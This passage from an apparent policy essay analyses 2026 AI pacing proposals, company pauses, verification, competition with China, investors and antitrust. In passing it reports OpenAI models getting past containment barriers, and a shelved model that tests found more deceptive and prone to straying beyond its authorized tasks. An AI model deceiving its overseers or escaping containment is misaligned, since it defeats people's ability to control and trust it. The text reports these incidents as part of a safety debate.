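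Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI would give evaluators access too. Musk, who supplies Anthropic with data center capacity, wrote, "Dario is right." Both replies appear in Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Agreeing in public commits them to very little, but outsiders can check whether OpenAI gives the evaluators access.

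Some critics saw the essay as a bid for market power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei might be sincere and agreed with him that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. But he thought that risk was a reason not to let the industry regulate itself, least of all when led by the company that was winning.

The companies still had to agree on what to do. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept one.

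On November 30, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI), and pace the frontier in general. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

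He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The two companies acted alone several times while these discussions were going on.

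| Company | What it held back | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for some of the largest runs | A security incident, and early signs of dangerous cyber abilities in Astra |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A security incident |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Poor results in alignment tests |
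| Anthropic, before December | Release of some new models | Until its misuse filters improve | Filters below the standard needed |
| Anthropic, before December | Full internal use of one model | Not disclosed | More testing and stronger monitoring |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 or later | Precaution |

OpenAI's two training pauses followed incidents in which its models got past barriers meant to contain them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the summer slowdown as a shift of resources toward safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI also slowed the release of new models.

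The September pause was shorter but covered OpenAI's most capable models, and OpenAI changed how it trains them. OpenAI says that by November it was running frontier training without live internet access and could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A company can make improvements like these without its rivals' cooperation, and they reduce the danger from its own models even if nobody copies them.

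GPT-6.1 Astra was a different case because OpenAI had already trained the model before shelving it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a model protects customers and costs revenue, but it need not slow research, since researchers can move straight to the next model.

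Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process. The passage from Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) shows that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, although news reports described the delay as a pause in releasing a model. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

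*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. This may matter more than the six-week delay, because the extra safety staff will still be there after the delay ends and pre-training starts.

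Anthropic will also try a short version of Amodei's speed limit. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Since the rule covers only that kind of research, Anthropic could presumably use the new model for alignment research immediately, which would give alignment researchers better tools than capability researchers for two weeks. Howard's rule was much stricter, because it would bind the leading company for as long as it led.

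### How much time the pauses bought

When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra-class models in August, the computing power used for that work fell by 59.2%. According to OpenAI, increases in other work offset about 85% of that drop, so the net reduction was only about 9% of the computing power that the Astra-class work had used before.

The restriction reduced activity around one potentially dangerous class of models. If OpenAI wanted to slow its research as a whole, the restriction mostly failed, unless the other work was much less useful for advancing the frontier. The computing figures don't show whether it was, because they measure how much work a company does rather than how much progress it makes.

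Anthropic's delay has a similar weakness. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic is postponing a training run but not the research around it. Its staff can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the run will benefit from them when it starts.

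Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be risking almost half its lead. A six-week delay can set one company back significantly and still make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. This is roughly what the companies mean when they say that slowing down alone doesn't work. But Lifland's figure counts only the lost time and leaves out any gains in security or alignment, which were the purpose of the delay.

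Waiting periods work better in Lifland's model because they apply again to each new AI system. He predicts that if Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout a rapid acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A rule of 60 to 90 days would delay research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. The longer estimates assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

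A company that slows down alone might achieve more by setting an example for others. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top." For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The promise about evaluators supports him, since Altman matched it almost immediately. But that promise was easy to make and slowed nobody down. After Anthropic announced its delay, which was a bigger sacrifice, Altman and Brockman voiced their own concerns and proposed shared limits, but did not announce a matching delay. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI or anyone else will follow.

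Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being in the lead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that, as Amodei concedes, a company in second place can also set a good example. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

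### Checking that a rival has stopped

Anthropic's promise to slow down depends on other developers doing so "in a verifiable manner". Anthropic describes detection as a lower standard than verification, but even detecting a training run would be much harder than detecting the things that arms-control treaties cover. A data center training a new model may look much like one serving customers, because both can use the same chips and a great deal of electricity. To verify a pause, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing and confirm that the company had no others hidden elsewhere.

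Anthropic says the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, proves that rivals can verify an agreement. But it says that such verification systems took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

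Checking is easier inside a company that cooperates. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Evaluators with such access could look at the training schedule, ask staff about it and see what the chips were used for.

They could also help settle doubts about Anthropic's own delay. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the pause would have slowed it very little. Another thought that faking a pause after such a public announcement would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. The risk of exposure is some protection, but employees may be less willing to speak up after OpenAI dismissed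 three safety researchers over how they handled sensitive information.

Evaluators' findings help other companies only if the evaluators can publish them. METR's published assessment of Anthropic's acceleration omitted most of its most informative evidence. A rival deciding whether to slow down would need an outsider it trusted to confirm, at the very least, that the training run had not begun, but it wouldn't need to see Anthropic's research secrets.

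The companies would also have to agree on what counts as slowing down. OpenAI could have truthfully reported a 59% cut in its Astra-class work in August while using nearly as much computing power as before. Limiting all the computing power a company uses for AI research would prevent it from shifting that power to other research. Lifland prefers such a limit for now. Amodei is open to it but more enthusiastic about blocking the training or deployment of more capable models until their safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for making models safer.

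The disagreement matters for verification because inspectors can count chips, while people with the same evidence may disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid such disputes. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. But Amodei's approach has the advantage of distinguishing careful companies from careless ones, which a limit on computing power would not do.

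OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It proposes using perplexity with other tests to decide when a model has reached an agreed threshold. Companies' scores would be comparable only if they ran the test on the same text, and the scores would measure a model's capability but not its safety.

### Rivals at home and in China

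Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and OpenAI lost some time to its own pauses in the summer and autumn. Anthropic may therefore have lost less of its lead by delaying than it would have with the same delay in June. This also suggests that rivals could slow down without a formal agreement by taking short pauses in turn, each waiting to see whether the others used the time to get ahead. But this would work only if the companies could see each other's pauses and each pause set its company back by about the same amount. OpenAI also paused because of its own problems, not in response to anything Anthropic had done.

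Competition from China makes a long pause harder, and Bessent has cited it in rejecting any pause. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay is much shorter than that lead, but the extra "year or two" he wants for alignment would use up all of it unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

Amodei supports talks with China and praised the White House for taking steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but he also wants to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips. These aims can conflict, since China may be less willing to accept limits while the United States is trying to hold it back. But a country that is falling behind may have more reason to accept an agreement that slows the leader.

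Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do alone. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

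That plan treats the two countries like the companies in the assurance game. The United States would move first to make China more confident that both could slow down. It would risk part of its lead to find out whether China had similar preferences. The sooner it could tell that China was still racing, the less of that lead it would lose. Whether this is worth trying depends on how many years of alignment work are needed, and Amodei and Lifland disagree about that much more than about the size of America's lead.

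### Investors

A company that slows down could lose money, staff and customers to its rivals. Berkowitz writes that it can be hard to imagine AI companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake, particularly if they aren't sure competitors will do the same. Anthropic took on new shareholders in November, when its stock began trading.

Nolan reports that after Anthropic first announced a delay, its shares rose about 7% when the market opened following Amodei's essay. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially as there were rumors that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Investors may also have welcomed better security, since a thief who took the model's weights could copy an extremely expensive product. But the rise is some evidence that a listed company can announce a short delay without its shares falling.

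A long pause would be a harder test. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic sees a potential market of more than $30 trillion. A six-week pause hardly changes that forecast, but investors might react very differently to a pause with no end date, or to one in which OpenAI took Anthropic's customers.

A company could also have commercial reasons to pause training, since the freed chips could serve paying customers. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but revenue from those customers could offset some of the cost of a pause.

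### Antitrust law

Companies in an assurance game need to convince one another that they will slow down, and the obvious way to do that is to talk. Antitrust law makes this risky. It generally lets a company decide to produce less, but competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking the law, because customers can end up with worse products or higher prices.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

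Companies can publicly agree that slowing down would be good without agreeing to slow down. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but the only specific step Altman matched was access for evaluators, which doesn't reduce anyone's output. The companies also paused separately, at different times and for different reasons. A promise like Anthropic's, to slow down if others do, is legally riskier. Rivals learn from it what Anthropic would do in return, which makes it useful but might also lead a court to see it as an invitation to collude.

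Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. They could both be right, because sharing methods for testing models probably carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing on how fast to improve them. Sharing methods could help every company make its models safer, but only an agreement on pace would directly slow AI development.

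In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which conversations were safe, and that might be enough for work on verification or shared tests. Guidance would protect companies less if they agreed on a pause, since private plaintiffs could still sue.

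An exemption also carries risks, because companies allowed to coordinate on safety could use their meetings to protect their profits or keep out newcomers. A narrow exemption could reduce these risks by requiring officials to attend, limiting what companies may discuss and expiring after a fixed period.

The law Amodei proposed in November would avoid much of the problem. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with one another. The government could also punish any company that broke the rule, which it could not do with an antitrust waiver alone.
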